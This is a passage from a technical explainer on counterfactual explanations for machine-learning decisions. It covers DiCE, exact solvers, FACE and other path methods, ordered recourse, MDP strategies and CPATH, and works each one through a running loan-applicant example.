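K is a table with one row and one column per counterfactual. The entry for a pair of counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them), so it is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The determinant, det(K), is a single number computed from the table. When there are only two counterfactuals, it is 1 minus the square of the entry for that pair.

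With the distances used above, the savings option and the income option are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 apart, so their entry is 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the determinant is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Savings of 5,000 and 5,400 are only 0.1 apart, which gives an entry of 0.91 and a determinant of 0.17. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. The savings and income pair then has a loss of 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.84 = −0.47, against 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.17 = 0.10 for the two savings options, so DiCE would select the savings and income pair even though its average distance is greater. Ever more extreme options would eventually raise the loss, because the determinant cannot exceed 1 while the distance can grow without limit.

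DiCE's validity loss also differs from Wachter's. For a model that outputs a probability, a squared loss with a target of 1 rewards further changes to the applicant even after the decision has changed, because the loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the output is past the threshold by a set margin. The choice of loss can greatly affect how far the counterfactual is from the original applicant. When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced their own threshold-based loss with a standard one that rewards certainty, the average distance on the law-school data rose from 0.37 to 0.97.

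Mothilal and colleagues requested up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people in four datasets. Nearly all the counterfactuals from DiCE were valid and distinct. On data about bail decisions, most of the ten from random restarts were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original person, as expected. Some were also useless as advice. DiCE suggested that someone with a low predicted income get married, and that a defendant refused bail change their race to white. Users can prevent such suggestions by fixing features or limiting their ranges, but the suggestion about race is useful to anyone checking the model for bias.

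### What the search needs from the model

Wachter's method, DiCE and PPCEF all use gradient descent. They compute the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, change the features slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. This requires access to the slopes and a model whose output changes smoothly. A neural network qualifies, but a collection of decision trees does not, because its output changes in steps. A small increase in savings usually leaves the output unchanged, but can change it a lot if it crosses a threshold in the trees.

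| Approach | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A smooth model and its slopes | A counterfactual that may be much further away than necessary |
| Search by queries | Only the model's answers | The same, often after many queries |
| Nearest real case | Stored cases with the model's answers | A case that really occurred, but often a distant one |
| Exact solving | The full model, in a form that a solver accepts | The nearest counterfactual, or a proof that none exists |

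Query-based methods try inputs and keep the ones that help. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes one called CFNOW, which first finds any change that flips the class, however large, and then trims it. For the loan, it might start with an income of 60,000 and savings of 10,000, check that the application still succeeds with the income back at 40,000, and then lower the savings to 5,000. Genetic algorithms keep a population of altered applicants and repeatedly combine and mutate the best ones. Sanderson and colleagues say that these algorithms explore more widely than gradient descent but are less efficient and less precise, and that they can return too many solutions to interpret.

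The nearest approved applicant in the lender's files might have an income of 40,000, savings of 6,000 and one missed payment. That is a valid counterfactual at a distance of 0.75, and it is guaranteed to be plausible because it describes a real person. A close match is likely with only three features, but when there are dozens, the nearest approved person may differ in most of them.

Exact methods treat the problem as constrained optimisation. For the loan, the program would minimise the distance subject to 2 × income + savings − 3 × missed payments ≥ 10, with missed payments fixed at 1. Such constraints are easy to add, so it is much easier to keep the counterfactual actionable than it is with gradients.

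Counterfactuals are harder to compute for tree ensembles. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes an integer program called OCEAN, which Vidal helped to develop. Yes-or-no variables record whether the altered applicant goes left or right at each level of each tree. Further constraints keep those choices consistent with one set of feature values, so the applicant can't go right at "savings of at least 5,000" in one tree and left at "savings below 4,000" in another. The program adds up the scores of the leaves the applicant reaches, requires the desired class to score highest, and minimises the distance from the original applicant. The same kind of constraint can exclude implausible outliers, because an isolation forest, a standard way of detecting unusual cases, is itself a collection of trees.

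Other solvers use logic. One, MACE, checks whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, and narrows down the distance by repeated halving. In a 2026 comparison, Vidal and Ferry report that constraint programming was the most versatile approach for tree ensembles. MaxSAT, which looks for the assignment that satisfies as many logical conditions as possible, did best when each tree cast a single vote.

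They argue that gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, overshoot badly, or find nothing when a counterfactual exists. Missing a counterfactual that exists is serious for a refused applicant. Cheon and colleagues found people in their credit data whom no feasible change could get approved, and only an exact method can distinguish them from people for whom the search failed. Exact methods require more computation. Solvers have become thousands of times faster since the early 2000s, but Vidal and Ferry still consider scale an important challenge.

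### Explanation or attack?

The same minimisation produces adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be when they are not equivalent.

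Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in meaning. "Savings of 5,000" refers to something in the applicant's life, whereas a faint pattern across thousands of pixels doesn't refer to anything a person could name. Wachter and colleagues add that attacks on images tend to change many variables slightly, and that the result seems to lie just outside the space of real images, which would make it close to the original but hardly a possible world in Lewis's sense.

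Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disputes that the two are formally equivalent. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be close to the original input, while an attacker can accept a larger change if it still causes a misclassification.

In the loan example, whether the approval is a misclassification depends on how the applicant gets the extra 2,000. If they save it over a year and become a safer borrower, the approval is correct. If they borrow it from a friend for the day of the application, the lender's model receives the same three numbers and gives the same approval, but it is wrong about the risk. The same x′ can therefore be good advice or a successful attack, and the objective does not distinguish between them.

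### Regions and rules instead of a point

A single counterfactual gives little information about nearby cases. For example, the applicant can't tell from it whether saving 6,000, or saving 4,000 and getting a small raise, would also be enough. This lender approves anyone with one missed payment if 2 × income + savings is at least 13. That condition describes the whole region of approvals open to the applicant, and the rule "savings of at least 5,000, with the same income" covers part of it. A later section uses user tests to address whether people find such regions easier to use than single points.

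When the model is a black box, the region has to be estimated, and *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do so. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate artificial cases around the applicant, then fits decision trees to the model's outputs for those cases. The path to the applicant's leaf becomes a rule for the refusal, and paths to approving leaves that need few changes become counterfactual rules. Regional counterfactual rules, from Amoukou and Brunel (2022), use the partitions of a random forest and keep to areas with plenty of data. AReS searches for rules that apply across a whole population.

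Gagliardi and colleagues' own method, RaMiCo, pairs refused cases with approved ones. It copies one feature at a time from the approved case into the refused one and runs the model on the result, so it needs no substitute model. Suppose the loan applicant is paired with an approved person who has an income of 60,000, savings of 4,000 and no missed payments. Copying the income gives a score of 12, which is enough for approval, so RaMiCo records "income from 40,000 to 60,000". Copying the savings gives only 9, which is still a refusal, so RaMiCo discards that change. Copying the payment record gives 11, so RaMiCo records that change too. It then groups the records by feature and class, and averages the starting and final values. If a second refused applicant was approved when their income was changed from 30,000 to 60,000, the rule would be that a rise in income from about 35,000 to 60,000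 turns a refusal into an approval.

The pairs come from cases close to the boundary, typical cases of each class, and random cases. To explain one decision, RaMiCo averages the records from the most similar refused cases, combining the features if there are several.

"Minimal" in the method's name refers to the number of features, not the size of the change. The rule sets an income of 60,000, though the applicant needs only 50,000. Because of the averaging, a rule may also fail for a given person. Gagliardi and colleagues tested this by applying the rules to each case and counting how often the model's decision changed as predicted. Across five datasets and two types of model, it did so 73.7% of the time for RaMiCo, 61.3% for LORE and 70.2% for rules from a single substitute tree. The substitute tree beat RaMiCo in four of the ten combinations, and RaMiCo's rules worked less than half the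 time on data about telecom customers. A point counterfactual that someone has checked against the model works every time, at least until the lender changes the model, so an applicant who gets a rule should want the same check for their own case.

### What current benchmarks favour

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and measures, and found that none was best overall. Among the methods for individual decisions, PPCEF and CCHVAE, which uses a different generative model, were almost always valid and scored high on plausibility. CADEX stayed closest to the original case, and DiCE changed the fewest features. CCHVAE took 12 seconds on average, while CEGP, which steers the search towards typical cases of the desired class, took almost eight minutes. Wachter's 2017 method did best on models that predict a number, but was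 compared with only one other method there. AReS, which produces population-wide rules, found a valid change for only 17% of people in a census dataset.

PPCEF's plausibility score deserves some suspicion. Two of the people who created the benchmark also created PPCEF, and the benchmark measures plausibility with the same type of density model that PPCEF optimises, so PPCEF will naturally score well. Its high validity doesn't depend on this.

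Reviewers recommend different methods. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* describes DiCE as well suited to finance and healthcare because it balances several criteria, while Vidal and Ferry prefer exact solving, particularly for tree ensembles. The *CEL* results can't be used to choose between them, because they cover logistic regression and neural networks but not tree ensembles or the integer-programming and logic-based methods for them. A lender that uses boosted trees would do better to start with an exact solver, because its result comes with a guarantee that a benchmark score can't provide.

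That guarantee, however, holds only for the chosen distance and constraints. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) points out that many quality measures contradict one another, and that even very similar methods can return different counterfactuals. If the spread for savings were 1 instead of 4, the same exact solver would return a counterfactual in which the loan applicant earns 10,000 more and savings stay the same.

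## What does a path to the counterfactual add to the end point?

"With savings of 5,000, we would have approved you" gives the applicant an end point. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) sets out the usual definition, in which the required change is a single step, calculated as the counterfactual minus the actual input. This subtraction leaves out how long it takes to save the money, whether the applicant should do something else first, and what they can still do if their circumstances change halfway.

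People often stop halfway. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes research on "iterative partial fulfillment", in which a user follows only part of the advice and then needs new advice for their new situation. Whether the first part was worth doing depends on where it leaves the user.

A counterfactual path supplies the steps in between. (CPATH, which the next section covers, uses "path" for something else, an ordered list of features.)

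### FACE: a route through real cases

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, make two complaints about nearest counterfactuals. The nearest point may be implausible, and even a plausible point may be out of reach from where the person is now. A low-skilled mortgage applicant whose advice is to double their salary may find that hard without improving their skills first. FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) therefore recommends only end points that it can reach through a chain of similar real cases:

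1. It treats every case in the data as a point and links two points if they are no further apart than a chosen threshold. The user can forbid certain links, such as any that would make a person younger.
2. It gives each link a weight, which depends on its length and on how common such cases are.
3. It lists the candidate end points, which are the cases that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence. They must also lie in a dense enough region.
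4. It runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, from the applicant to the candidates.

Suppose the lender's files contain four cases besides the applicant's, each with one missed payment. Income is in tens of thousands and savings are in thousands, as before.

| Case | Income | Savings | Score | Decision | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
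| A (the applicant) | 4 | 3 | 8 | Refused | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 9 | Refused | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 10 | Approved | 2 |
| D | 4.5 | 4 | 10 | Approved | 1.12 |
| E | 5.1 | 3 | 10.2 | Approved | 1.1 |

Distances are measured in a straight line in these units, so 10,000 of income counts as much as 1,000 of savings. If links can be up to 1.05 long, only three exist: A to B (1), B to C (1) and B to D (0.5). E is the nearest approved case (C would be with Wachter's scaled distance), but E has no links. FACE can go through B to reach D, with a total length of 1.5, or C, with a total length of 2. If we ignore density for now, it recommends D, which means the applicant would save another 1,000 and then increase their income by 5,000.

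The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.9, A has no links, so FACE finds no counterfactual. At 1.15, A links directly to E, and FACE recommends the same single jump as a nearest-point method. Poyiadzi and colleagues got the same pattern with one version of FACE on two-dimensional toy data: it found no counterfactual with 2 neighbours per point and a threshold of 0.25, a good one with 4 neighbours and 0.35, and a bad one with 10 neighbours and 0.80. They start with strict settings and relax them until a counterfactual appears. They could see on a plot which results were good, but a lender whose data has thirty features can't check the results that way.

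The weight of a link is its length times −log(density at its midpoint), so a link through a sparse region weighs more than an equally long link through a dense one. Suppose the density is 0.5 halfway between A and B and halfway between B and C, but only 0.1 halfway between B and D. With natural logarithms, the multipliers are 0.69 and 2.30. The route to C has a total weight of 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 (added before rounding) and the route to D has a total weight of 0.69 + 1.15 = 1.84, so FACE would recommend C, even though its route is longer. Two other versions use the distances between neighbouring cases as a proxy for density instead of estimating it.

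A lender could store one general graph and adapt it to each applicant. If an applicant rules out changing jobs, FACE deletes the links that involve a job change and searches again. But the lender needs a new graph if an applicant rates the difficulty of changes differently, for example by counting a job change as twice as hard as a change of marital status.

I think the main weakness of the chain of cases is that B and D are two other people, and the files don't show that anyone ever moved from B's position to D's. A dense chain shows that people exist at every stage, which is some reason to think the stages are possible, but those people could equally have stayed where they are for years. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave it to future work to check how well the suggestions match real changes. Besides the toy data, they tested FACE on two images of a handwritten zero, which it turned into an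 eight through a smooth series of real images.

### Paths that don't use the files directly

FACE also has practical problems. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), the implementation in the software library CARLA needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so the researchers used only a sample of their data. For the 120,268 people in the Give Me Some Credit data, a full table of links would have more than 14 billion entries. The advice would also reveal D's income and savings, which is a privacy problem because D is a real customer.

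*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2025) uses the data only to train a density model, then treats sparse regions as obstacles, as a robot's route planner treats walls. The method draws a line with a chosen number of bends from the applicant to a counterfactual. A genetic algorithm moves the bends and the end point to minimise the total of −log(density) along the line, and a penalty setting controls how strongly the line avoids sparse regions.

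On 15 synthetic datasets, Valero-Leal and colleagues' method found simpler and more actionable counterfactuals than existing methods did. But they define an actionable path as one with a low total of −log(density), which their method minimises and FACE only approximates. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well the method minimises that total than of whether people could follow the paths.

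Building the path locally takes less computation. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) takes a known counterfactual and builds a path toward it one point at a time, favoring points that lie in its direction and in dense regions. The strict version requires the density to be high enough at every point along a link, while a more flexible version requires only a high enough average.

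Connections through the data can also help to choose an end point without prescribing a route. *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) replaces ordinary distance with diffusion distance, which favours counterfactuals that are well connected to the input through the data. E would do badly on this measure because it has no neighbours.

### Which change should come first?

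In the FACE example, saving came before the raise only because the files happened to contain B. Other methods base the order on how one change affects the next.

Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi (2019), in *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, treat advice to a refused loan applicant as a short program whose instructions a person carries out. Their method searches over sequences of predefined actions and uses a technique from adversarial attacks to decide how large each action should be.

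Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, go further by making the cost of a step depend on the steps before it. Their method, OrdCE, minimises

distance cost + γ × ordering cost

where γ sets how much the order matters. The ordering cost adds up the work left at each step:

work at this step = planned change − sum over earlier steps of (effect on this feature × work done)

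Suppose that each extra 10,000 of income also adds 2,000 to the applicant's savings, while extra savings have no effect on income. To reach D, the applicant needs 0.5 more income and 1 more in savings. If the applicant raises income first, the work is 0.5, because the extra income also adds the required 2 × 0.5 = 1 to savings. If the applicant raises savings first, the work is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, three times as much for the same end point.

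Taking the order of actions into account can also change which counterfactual is best. On synthetic loan data, a standard method advised raising income by 5, while OrdCE advised raising job skill by 1 and then income by 6. In this dataset, one extra level of job skill raises income by 6, so the applicant only has to work on job skill. OrdCE's advice would be worse by the sparsity criterion because it changes two features instead of one.

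OrdCE assumes that a feature doesn't change again once the person has finished changing it, which can produce odd advice. In another example from the same data, the plan is to raise health by 3, daily working hours by 1 and income by 4. Each extra hour of work lowers health by 0.5. OrdCE recommends improving health before increasing the hours, because that takes 3 units of work on health instead of 3.5. But its formula leaves out any harm the longer hours do afterwards, which would reduce the person's gain in health to 2.5.

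*Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (Naumann and Ntoutsi, 2021) gives each action a basic effort and multiplies it by a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on what the person has already done. In its example, someone wants a degree, a developer job and a move to the United States. Moving first, then changing job, then studying takes a total effort of 27.5, while studying first, then moving, then changing job takes 22.5. Studying before the move halves the effort of the degree, because tuition is cheaper outside the United States, and the new job is easier to get for someone who already has the degree and lives in the United States.

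A path can also include steps that the end point doesn't show. Naumann and Ntoutsi describe a person who cuts their working hours to study and returns to their original hours afterwards. Comparing the start and end points shows no change in hours, although the cut may make the degree possible. The method adds such a detour only if it reduces the total effort.

Both methods require the effects of one feature on another as input. Kanamori and colleagues estimate these effects from data or take them from experts, while Naumann and Ntoutsi write them into a graph. If the effects are wrong, the order is wrong too.

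### When a step may fail

A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for steps with uncertain results. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A person's strategy specifies how likely they are to choose each action in each state. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) looks for the smallest change to a person's strategy that brings the probability of a bad outcome below a set limit.

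Their running example is also a loan, but it concerns the application procedure instead of the lender's scoring formula. An impatient client fills out the form without advice and makes a mistake 5% of the time, after which they always end up quitting. The bank grants half of the correct applications immediately and sends the rest back for rework. At that point the client quits 70% of the time and resubmits 30% of the time, and the bank rejects 20% of resubmissions. Quitting counts as a rejection, so the probability of rejection is

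0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411

The client wants the probability of rejection to be at most 0.2. The closest strategy that achieves this changes only one decision. The client quits at the rework stage 14% of the time instead of 70%, which lowers the probability to just under 0.2.

Kobialka and colleagues measure closeness by adding the number of states where the strategy changes, the average change and the largest change. This makes sense for a bank that wants to know how many more clients it needs to keep, but "quit with probability 0.14" is strange advice for a single client. Never quitting at the rework stage would lower the client's rejection probability further, to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.145, and would be much easier to explain. The method doesn't return that strategy because it is further from what the client does now.

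They tested the method on records from a programming-skills service, two sets of bank loan records and Spotify listening sessions. On the first three datasets, no computation took much more than five seconds. The Spotify models were much larger, with up to 10,000 states. Every run on the models built from at least half of the sessions timed out when the limit was between 0.17 and 0.33, where the problem was hardest.

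In Kobialka and colleagues' sample advice for one of the bank datasets, the probability of a negative outcome falls from 0.64 to 0.09 if the client continues after the first offer instead of cancelling. But the advice is to increase the probability of "Nabellen offer" in "state q9", which someone would have to translate before a customer could use it.

Sequences can also explain past decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) takes a sequence of past actions and looks for one that differs in at most k actions and could have led to a better outcome. The paper tests this on data from cognitive behavioural therapy, where the question might be whether a different choice in a few sessions would have helped a patient more. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare an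 agent's actual sequence with a counterfactual one.

Looking back requires stronger assumptions than planning ahead. The observed sequence shows only what happened after the actions the therapist took, so a causal model has to estimate what would have happened after other actions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that many causal models usually fit the same data and give different answers, and proposes reporting a range that covers all of them. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2025) adds that as the alternative sequence moves away from the observed one, the observation may stop having any influence on it, in which case the explanation is no longer about that particular patient. Kobialka and colleagues avoid both problems because they change the strategy instead of reconstructing what would have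 happened in one past case.

### The explanatory multiverse

A method that returns several paths leaves the user to choose between them. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, argue that the choice should depend on how the paths relate to one another as well as on their length. Their "explanatory multiverse" is the set of all the paths from a person's situation to the available counterfactuals, including where the paths run together and where they separate. They want three properties to guide the choice:

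- Agency is the number of choices, leading to different counterfactuals, that a person has along the way.
- Loss of opportunity is the share of counterfactuals that a step puts out of reach unless the person goes back. For example, taking a full-time job may rule out higher education.
- Choice complexity is the loss of opportunity that builds up along a path. It is lower when the paths separate late, because the person doesn't have to commit early.

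In the FACE example, saving 1,000 takes the applicant to B and leaves both C and D available, so they can take this step before knowing whether the raise will come through. If it does, they go to D, and if it doesn't, they save another 1,000 and go to C. The two paths share their first unit of length, which is half of the path to C and two-thirds of the path to D.

With real data, paths rarely coincide exactly. Sokol and colleagues divide each path into the same number of sections and treat two paths as separate once the gap between them exceeds a threshold. In one illustration with ten sections, the paths separate after the third section with a threshold of 0.1, after the fifth with 0.25, and never with 0.5 or more. The choice of threshold therefore partly determines how long the applicant can wait before committing to one path.

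#### Branching factor

The branching factor is meant to measure agency. Sokol and colleagues first describe it as the number of paths available at a step, but their graph method uses the distances from a point to the alternative counterfactuals. For handwritten digits, they use the negative logarithm of the average distance, so a point scores higher when the alternatives are closer. A path's score is the average of its points' scores.

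They illustrate this with two paths that turn a 1 into a 9 through real images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The alternatives are the other digits. The shorter path has a branching factor of 0.38 and the longer one 0.41, so switching to another digit is easier on the longer path, but only slightly. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of 0.03 means the alternatives are about 3% closer.

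An optional setting, γ, multiplies the score of each successive point by a higher power of γ. Sokol and colleagues write that a γ above 1 rewards early branching, but in the printed formula it gives more weight to later points, so rewarding early branching requires a γ below 1.

#### Opportunity potential

Opportunity potential combines the three properties in one number. It is the fraction of the way to one counterfactual that a person can travel while still getting closer to another.

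Let z_a be the vector from the actual input to counterfactual a, and z_b the vector from the same input to counterfactual b. After a fraction l of the way to a, the person has moved by l × z_a, and the squared distance to b is

|l z_a − z_b|² = l² (z_a·z_a) − 2l (z_a·z_b) + z_b·z_b

The dot product z_a·z_b multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results. Setting the slope with respect to l to zero gives the point where the person is closest to b:

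l = (z_a·z_b) / (z_a·z_a)

A negative value becomes 0, because the person immediately starts moving away from b. A value above 1 becomes 1, because they get closer to b all the way. The minus sign that the paper puts in front of the fraction comes from the derivation in its appendix, where the second vector runs from b to the input. The sign must be removed when both vectors start at the input.

In the loan example, let z_a = (1, 0) be a raise of 10,000 with no extra savings, and let z_b = (0.5, 1) be the change that leads to D. The dot product z_a·z_b is 0.5 and z_a·z_a is 1, so the potential of a with respect to b is 0.5. This means the applicant also gets closer to D during the first half of the raise. The potential of b with respect to a is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, since z_b·z_b is 1.25.

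C, with a change of (0, 2), completes the comparison. The averages in the table include each path's score of 1 with itself, as Sokol and colleagues' averages do.

| Path taken | Towards income of 50,000 | Towards D | Towards C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 50,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D (some of each) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C (savings only) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

D does best because changing both features a little is useful for either alternative. As with any distance, the units matter. With Wachter's spreads, the 0.4 would become 1 and the 1 next to C would become 0.4.

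A path can also score high while covering little of the distance to the alternative. Suppose another approved case has an income of 50,000 and savings of 13,000, a change of (1, 10). The income-only path has a potential of 1 with respect to this case because every part of the raise brings the applicant closer to it, but the distance only falls from 10.05 to 10. The potential measures how long the applicant keeps getting closer along the path, not how much closer they get.

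On a graph, the calculation follows the shortest path to a and checks at each point whether the shortest remaining route to b is still getting shorter. On the way to D, the step to B shortens the route to C from 2 to 1, but the next step lengthens it again. The potential is therefore 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, compared with 1 in the straight-line version.

### Longer paths in exchange for more options

Sokol and colleagues built the graph version into a program called FACELIFT, which extends FACE. FACELIFT finds the 5 or 10 closest counterfactuals and returns the one with the highest opportunity potential. They compared it with FACE, GrowingSphere and Prototype. GrowingSphere and Prototype normally return only end points, so they constructed paths for those two afterwards.

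Three of the six datasets are about people's finances, and three contain images: MNIST, chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and breast ultrasounds (BreastMNIST). MNIST appears twice in the table because the alternatives to the chosen 9 were other digits in one entry and other nines in the other. The FACELIFT results are for the version that chooses from 5 counterfactuals.

| Dataset | Shortest distance among the other methods | FACE distance | FACELIFT distance | Best opportunity potential among the other methods | FACELIFT opportunity potential |
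|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.14 | 2.16 | 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Adult Income | 2.64 | 3.59 | 3.71 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Credit Default | 0.58 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| MNIST, other digits | 71.66 | 79.33 | 103.95 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, other nines | 71.66 | 79.33 | 105.97 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 21.38 | 23.15 | 29.75 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| BreastMNIST | 25.34 | 28.58 | 33.54 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

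FACELIFT had the highest opportunity potential every time, as expected, because it was the only method that selected for it. That result is less informative than the extra distance to its counterfactuals, which Sokol and colleagues call small. Compared with FACE, the extra distance was between 3% and 34%. But on German Credit and Credit Default, FACELIFT's counterfactuals were more than twice as far away as those of the method that produced the closest ones. A refused applicant might reasonably prefer a shorter path, particularly if they are confident of finishing it.

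Choosing from more candidates raised the opportunity potential further, but the gains soon shrank while the distance kept growing. Sokol and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the number of candidates small. A longer path isn't always more flexible. In one MNIST example, the shortest path had an opportunity potential of 0.14, the third shortest 0.62 and the fourth 0.35.

None of these experiments involved users. Poyiadzi and colleagues did not test FACE on users either, and Kanamori and colleagues and Kobialka and colleagues left user studies to future work. The case for paths therefore depends on an assumption about what people want. Sokol and colleagues expect people to value the extra options, but acknowledge that these could also overload them. They suggest grouping similar paths and showing an overview first, with more detail as the person progresses. A useful test would give refused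 loan applicants either an end point or a path, change their circumstances partway through, and compare how many in each group still got the loan.

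## How can paths through the features explain a whole model?

A regulator may want to know how a lender's model behaves across all applicants, which a route for one refused person doesn't show. *Explainable AI with counterfactual paths* (Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called CPATH for explaining a whole model. Its paths are ordered lists of features, such as "income, then missed payments", rather than routes a person could follow. A list counts as a path if scrambling those features across the dataset, one after another, changes many of the model's predictions.

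### Shuffling one feature at a time

CPATH builds on permutation importance, a widely used way to measure how much a model relies on a feature. To measure the importance of income, the lender shuffles the income column, so each applicant keeps their own savings and payment record but gets someone else's income. If the model predicted repayment correctly for 90% of applicants before the shuffle and 75% after, income has an importance of 15 percentage points. A feature the model ignores has an importance of zero.

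CPATH differs in two ways. It shuffles several features in succession without restoring the earlier ones, and it counts changed predictions instead of errors, so it doesn't need to know who actually repaid. It works like this:

1. Draw a feature at random and shuffle its values across the dataset.
2. Compute p, the share of cases whose predicted class differs from the original prediction.
3. If p is high enough, store the list of features shuffled so far and stop. Otherwise draw another feature and shuffle that too.
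4. Give up on a list once it has reached a maximum length, k, without changing enough predictions.
5. Start again with fresh data, usually a thousand times or more.

Suppose the lender has only four applicants and requires more than 40% of the decisions to change. The first applicant is the refused one from earlier. CPATH draws income and then missed payments.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Original score | After shuffling income | After also shuffling missed payments |
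|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8, refused | 6, refused | 9, refused |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 14, approved | 12, approved | 9, refused |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10, approved | 16, approved | 16, approved |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11, approved | 9, refused | 9, refused |

Shuffling income changes one decision in four, which is not enough. Shuffling missed payments as well raises that to two, so CPATH stores the path (income, missed payments).

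With a threshold of 20%, CPATH would have stored (income) without ever shuffling missed payments. The threshold also has to suit the data. If a model approves half of all applicants, about half of the new predictions will match the old ones by chance even after every feature is shuffled, so p levels off near 50%. If a model approves 95% of people before and after the shuffling, p levels off near 10%, and a threshold of 40% would produce no paths.

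Pfeifer and colleagues also describe a version without a threshold, which stops with probability p after each shuffle. If shuffling income changes 25% of the decisions and the search continues, the next feature has at least roughly a 25% chance of completing the path, even if the model ignores it.

### From paths to importance scores

CPATH then combines the stored paths into a graph with one node per feature. A path of length l adds k − l + 1 to the link from each of its features to the next, so shorter paths add more per link. Take k = 3 and suppose the lender's search has produced three paths:

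| Stored path | Length | Added to each link | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, missed payments | 2 | 2 | income → missed payments |
| savings, missed payments | 2 | 2 | savings → missed payments |
| savings, income, missed payments | 3 | 1 | savings → income, income → missed payments |

A feature's importance is the total weight of the links that point to it, divided by the total weight of all the links, which is 6 here. Missed payments receive 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, income receives 1 and savings receive 0, so their importances are 5/6, 1/6 and 0.

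CPATH counts arrivals because a search stops as soon as enough predictions have changed. The last feature in a path is the one that took the share of changed predictions over the threshold, and a feature with a large effect will do that often. This way of giving credit is rough, because features in the middle of a path get as much as the last one, and the first feature gets nothing, however many predictions it changed. Savings score 0 in the example only because they came first both times, even though each extra 1,000 adds a point to every applicant's score. If CPATH had drawn the same three features in the order income, savings, missed payments, savings would have scored 1/6 and income 0. These effects of order should largely even out over thousands of random paths.

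A path with one feature has no links, so the published pseudocode adds k to a link from the feature to itself. If missed payments alone had changed enough decisions once, that path would have added 3 to such a link, and the importances would have become 8/9, 1/9 and 0.

A path that took six features to change enough predictions can add more weight to the graph than a path that took one, despite the penalty for length. This is because the penalty applies to each link, and longer paths have more links. With k = 10, a one-feature path adds 10 and a two-feature path adds 9, but a six-feature path adds five links of 5 each, for a total of 25.

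Pfeifer and colleagues offer another way to calculate importance from the graph. A marker moves from feature to feature, following each outgoing link with a probability proportional to its weight. A feature's importance is the share of time the marker spends there in the long run (the stationary distribution). From savings, the marker would go to missed payments two-thirds of the time and to income one-third of the time. No stored path continues beyond missed payments, so the calculation needs an extra rule. If the marker restarts at a random feature, the importances are 9/16 for missed payments, 4/16 for income and 3/16 for savings. The ranking is the same as before, but savings no longer look irrelevant.

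### How well do the scores hold up?

In a doctoral thesis on interpretable machine learning, Koenig argues that the field struggles to evaluate interpretability because it mixes up different goals. Pfeifer and colleagues do separate two goals, asking whether CPATH finds the features a model relies on and whether it finds the features that matter in the data.

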